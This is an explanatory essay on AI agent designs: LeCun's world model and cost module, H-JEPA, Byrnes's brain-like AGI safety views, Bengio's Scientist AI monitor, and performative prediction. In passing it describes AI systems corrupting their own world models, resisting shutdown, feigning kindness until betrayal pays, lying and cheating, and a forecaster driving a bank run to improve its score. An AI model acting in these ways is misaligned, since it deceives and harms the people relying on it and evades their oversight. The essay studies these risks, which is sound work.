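LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides an agent into six modules. Perception estimates the current situation, the world model predicts what would follow from a series of actions, and the actor proposes the actions. A short-term memory stores situations and their costs, and a "configurator" adjusts the other modules to the task. The cost module computes a single number for the agent's discomfort:

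cost = intrinsic cost + the critic's estimate of later intrinsic cost

Designers write the intrinsic cost by hand, and training never changes it. It might be high when a robot's battery is low or its hand is near a fire. LeCun wants it fixed so that the agent can't drift into bad behaviour by changing what counts as bad. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds that the intrinsic cost can include violations of built-in rules. The critic learns from memory which situations tend to lead to high intrinsic cost later.

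Most of the parameters in LeCun's system belong to the world model, which learns from prediction errors, so he gives reward "a relatively minor role" in what the system learns. To choose an action, the agent imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the results and adds up their costs. It then uses the gradient of the total cost to improve the sequence. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

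The same gradient could also corrupt the model by changing its predictions to reduce the predicted cost. Suppose a robot's model correctly predicts that a pan handle starts at 20 degrees and warms by 20 degrees a minute on the flame. The robot plans to grip the handle after four minutes, when it will be at 100 degrees, and its cost counts every degree above 50. It can bring the predicted cost to zero by gripping after a minute and a half. But lowering the warming rate in its model from 20 to 7.5 would do the same, and the robot would then grip a handle at 100 degrees while predicting 50.

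LeCun leaves this possibility open, since he writes that the cost gradient can pass back through the world model and perception for learning as well as planning. An engineer can rule it out by letting the gradient change the planned actions but not the model. Task goals would still influence the model through selection, because the configurator prepares it for the current task and LeCun suggests training it to predict extra variables that designers know to be relevant.

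### LeCun's design in 2026

LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion. LeCun and his colleagues have since built a working version of the predictive half of his design.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models. Each level computes its own features and predicts them further ahead than the level below does. A penalty prevents collapse, as in Robine and colleagues' agent. Training uses recorded observations and actions but no reward. After training, the system receives a picture of the goal, and the top level searches for a coarse plan whose predicted result has features close to the goal's. Each lower level works toward a result predicted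 by the level above, and the lowest level produces the movements.

The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% of the time with three. It also needed less computation to plan with three levels.

Zhang and colleagues also trained separate networks to read information out of each level. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, which swing too fast to predict far ahead. In another environment, the higher levels kept track of the agent but not of a distracting object that sometimes jumped to a random place. The hierarchy therefore selected what to keep without reward, but it did so based on how predictable the information was rather than how important, so it would presumably also lose track of a dangerous object that jumped around at random. In tasks such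 as placing a cube, where the fast and slow parts of the scene changed at more similar speeds, the higher levels discarded little.

Adding levels didn't always help. A three-level system did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were short and it could use only 58% as many of the recorded steps as the one-level system. For videos of real robots, the researchers also trained the system to infer the robot's actions, as Burchi and Timofte did with MuDreamer.

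H-JEPA uses distance from a goal picture in place of the hand-written cost and critic in LeCun's full design, so it doesn't test those parts. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) makes H-JEPA's planning faster. Instead of improving plans over dozens of rounds, the system proposes several in a single pass and takes the best. The world model stays frozen throughout, so a planner can improve without any change to the beliefs it plans with.

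### Byrnes's brain-like design

Byrnes describes a similar arrangement in *The technical alignment problem*, a post in his series on the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). Programmers write a reward function, which serves the same role as inborn drives such as hunger and pain. A "thought generator" proposes plans built from the concepts in the agent's world model. A value function learns from past rewards to estimate how good each plan is, and the agent drops plans that score badly.

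He illustrates the division with someone who has no social instincts and watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns from watching that people who queue get ice cream, but this is a reason to queue only for someone who already likes ice cream. The observer's desires come from something other than watching.

Byrnes thinks this division is also the source of the danger. Keeping beliefs separate from reward makes the beliefs more trustworthy but doesn't make the goals safe. An AGI could understand exactly what its designers want and still not want it, because better predictions don't change its reward function. The designers might write a reward function that misses their intention, or the value function might learn the wrong values from a good one. He also argues that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

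His argument that prediction is a safer way to train than reward is about language models. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) calls their pretraining "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person who sees someone write the letter "a" learns something about that person, while a language model trained on a text containing the letter "a" becomes more likely to write "a" itself. The model therefore picks up people's behaviour along with their knowledge, and the kindness in human writing is usually sincere. Reward training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. It can't favour a reliably kind assistant over one that is kind only until betrayal would earn more, because both earn the same reward until then.

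Byrnes uses partly made-up figures to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular difficult proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences raises it to 1%, and training on checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the other two steps together multiply it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, a little less than the 99% he attributes to it.

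The argument is about how models behave and doesn't show that pretraining gives them truer beliefs. A model that imitates text also imitates its fiction and mistakes. Byrnes acknowledges that models may not generalise as people do, and mentions death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. His claim that rewards for correct answers increase scheming rests partly on general reasoning and partly on users' reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more.

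He also thinks imitation is safe but limited, because a system that copies people is poor at working things out beyond what people already know. Developers can add reward training to get past this limit, but he worries about that step.

### A forecaster without a reward

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories to explain the available data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would not act in the world or try to please anyone. Suppose it gives an 80% chance to the theory that a flame has heated a pan's handle and a 20% chance to the theory that the handle is insulated. The chance of a burn from touching the handle is 90% under the first theory and 5% under the second. The Scientist AI would put the overall chance at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%.

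One planned use is to check the actions of other AI systems. If a robot proposes to grip the handle and people accept at most a 1% risk of a burn, the check blocks the action. People could raise the limit to 5% without changing the forecast. Unlike the learner in the lion example, the system outputs the probability itself, and people set the threshold. Someone still has to define harm precisely enough for the system to predict it, and if the definition is bad, the system would accurately predict the wrong thing.

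Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build such a system. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has produced a formal safety case for a monitor that would judge and block other models. A safety case is an argument that a system will be safe under stated assumptions, so it can't replace tests of a trained system. LawZero will spend part of its 300 million Canadian dollars in government funding on more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

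### What the separation costs

Blocking reward gradients from the world model is simple, but the agent loses reward's help in selecting what to remember. The Dreamer experiments suggest that this help matters little when the model has to reconstruct whole images, and more when it predicts only features. Designers can partly make up for losing it with a larger model, or with extra prediction targets for things they know are important, such as a ball one pixel wide.

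A blocked gradient also doesn't prevent an agent from choosing plans for which its model is too optimistic. Suppose 100 plans would each cause the agent 10 units of harm, and the model's estimates of that harm have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average. The agent picks that plan, expecting 2.5 units of harm, and suffers 10. This happens even though reward never changed the model, because searching for the best plan selects the most optimistic error. If the agent survives the plan, it can then correct the estimate.

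Designers can also have the system state probabilities and train it with a proper scoring rule. Calibration rewards for language models show that this can work, but it requires outcomes that someone can check, and many of them when the events are rare. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster that says 1% beats one that says 2% by an average of only about 0.003 per forecast on the logarithmic score. About 2,000 forecasts must resolve before the total lead is twice as large as its typical random variation. Questions about the distant future, or about actions nobody takes, may never be scored.

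Designers can also let one part of the system choose what to observe and train another part only to predict the results, as Keller and colleagues did with curious agents. Reward then doesn't change what the model learns from each observation, but it still affects which observations the model gets. For example, a robot might work in a kitchen with 1,000 pans, 300 of them hot. To avoid burns, it has a 2% chance of touching each hot pan and a 90% chance of touching each cold one. It will touch about 6 hot pans and 630 cold ones, so a model trained on this record will estimate that about 1% of pans are hot, when the true share is 30%.

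If the designers know these probabilities, they can correct the record by dividing each count by the chance that the robot would touch such a pan. This gives 6/0.02 = 300 hot pans and 630/0.9 = 700 cold ones, which are the correct totals. But the estimate of 300 depends on only six touches. The robot could easily have touched four or eight hot pans instead, and the estimate would have been 200 or 400. If it had never touched a hot pan, no correction would help. To get a more reliable estimate, the robot would have to touch more hot pans and be burned more often.

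### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens. In a standard counterexample, depositors who hear that a bank run is likely may rush to withdraw their money. The table gives invented figures for how they might react to each public forecast, and the forecast's expected logarithmic score.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
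|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | −0.38 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.69 |
| 90% | 99% | −0.13 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.06 |

A forecaster who announces a 10% chance of the run is exactly right, but would score better by announcing 90%, which helps cause the run, and better still by announcing 99%. The 99% forecast is also exactly right once announced, so later checks of its calibration would find no fault. Causing the run improves the forecaster's score because a near-certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one, much as forecasters who choose their own topics can score better by choosing easy ones.

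The best-scoring forecast can also be false. Suppose the actual chance of an event is 20% plus 0.6 times the announced chance. Only an announcement of 50% then matches the actual chance, and its expected score is −0.693. Announcing 83% raises the actual chance to only about 70%, but the expected score improves to −0.665 because the benefit of a less uncertain outcome outweighs the penalty for exaggerating.

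Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general phenomenon *performative prediction* in 2020. They studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on the outcomes that followed its earlier predictions. In the last example, if a model first predicted a 90% chance of a run, runs would occur 74% of the time. Retraining would lower the prediction to 74%, then 64%, then 59%, approaching 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way under certain conditions, including a weak enough reaction to the predictions. With the stronger reaction in the table, retraining could raise a prediction from 50% to 99%.

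It therefore matters whether developers use the score as a loss on recorded outcomes or as a reward for acting. Training on a record changes only the forecast, because the outcome has already happened. Reward training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, which can include frightening the depositors. For this kind of reason, Bengio and colleagues propose fixing the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world. The drawback of training on records is that old ones go out of date, and newer ones may already contain the effects of the system's forecasts.

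They also suggest restricting the system to *counterfactual* questions. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed having a forecaster predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. A random draw decides which answers stay sealed, and only those are scored. Depositors can't react to a sealed forecast, so the forecaster does best by stating the chance of a run among depositors who have heard nothing. People lose the use of the sealed forecasts, which could be a serious loss when the question is urgent. The forecasts they do read describe what would happen if nobody read them, so they have to work out the effect of publication some other way.

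Changing the scoring rule helps in some cases. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that, if a forecast has a limited influence on a yes-or-no event, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring announcement as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. They also proved that no rule can do this in general when there are more than two outcomes. Even a perfect rule wouldn't settle the bank example, where 10% and 99% are both self-consistent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so choosing between them requires a judgment about whether a bank run is bad.

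### Who chooses the experiments?

Silver and colleagues object that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions. If they are right, a system without goals might never run the experiments it needs to find out what causes what. LeCun thinks a learner could in principle derive the laws of motion by watching, but doubts that passive data will cover enough of a complex environment. He regards it as an open question how much a system can learn by watching a fixed scene, by directing its gaze, by watching others act, by moving through the world, and by acting on it.

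One reply is that a system can work out which experiment would be most informative without wanting to run it. In the example of the two lights, a forecaster might give equal chances to the three accounts of what controls them. If someone turns A on, B has an 80% chance of being on if A controls it, and a 50% chance otherwise. The forecaster is more uncertain about B before the test than it expects to be once it knows which account is true, and the difference is the information it can expect from one trial:

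0.97 bits − 0.91 bits = about 0.06 bits

Watching the lights would give 0 bits, so the test is better. This estimate is a forecast like any other, and people can decide whether to act on it. The calculation doesn't account for harm, so they can also reject an informative experiment that would hurt someone.

The arrangement is slow if people have to approve every trial, because at 0.06 bits per trial it needs many of them. A laboratory could automatically run whichever experiment the forecaster ranks highest, but the forecaster and the laboratory would then form an agent with information as its goal. Byrnes thinks that a curiosity drive makes an AGI less safe, since satisfying its own curiosity isn't what its designers ultimately want from it. LeCun would accept such a drive and put it in the fixed intrinsic cost, alongside the terms for heat and damage, so that a robot would have reason to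 study the flame without touching it.
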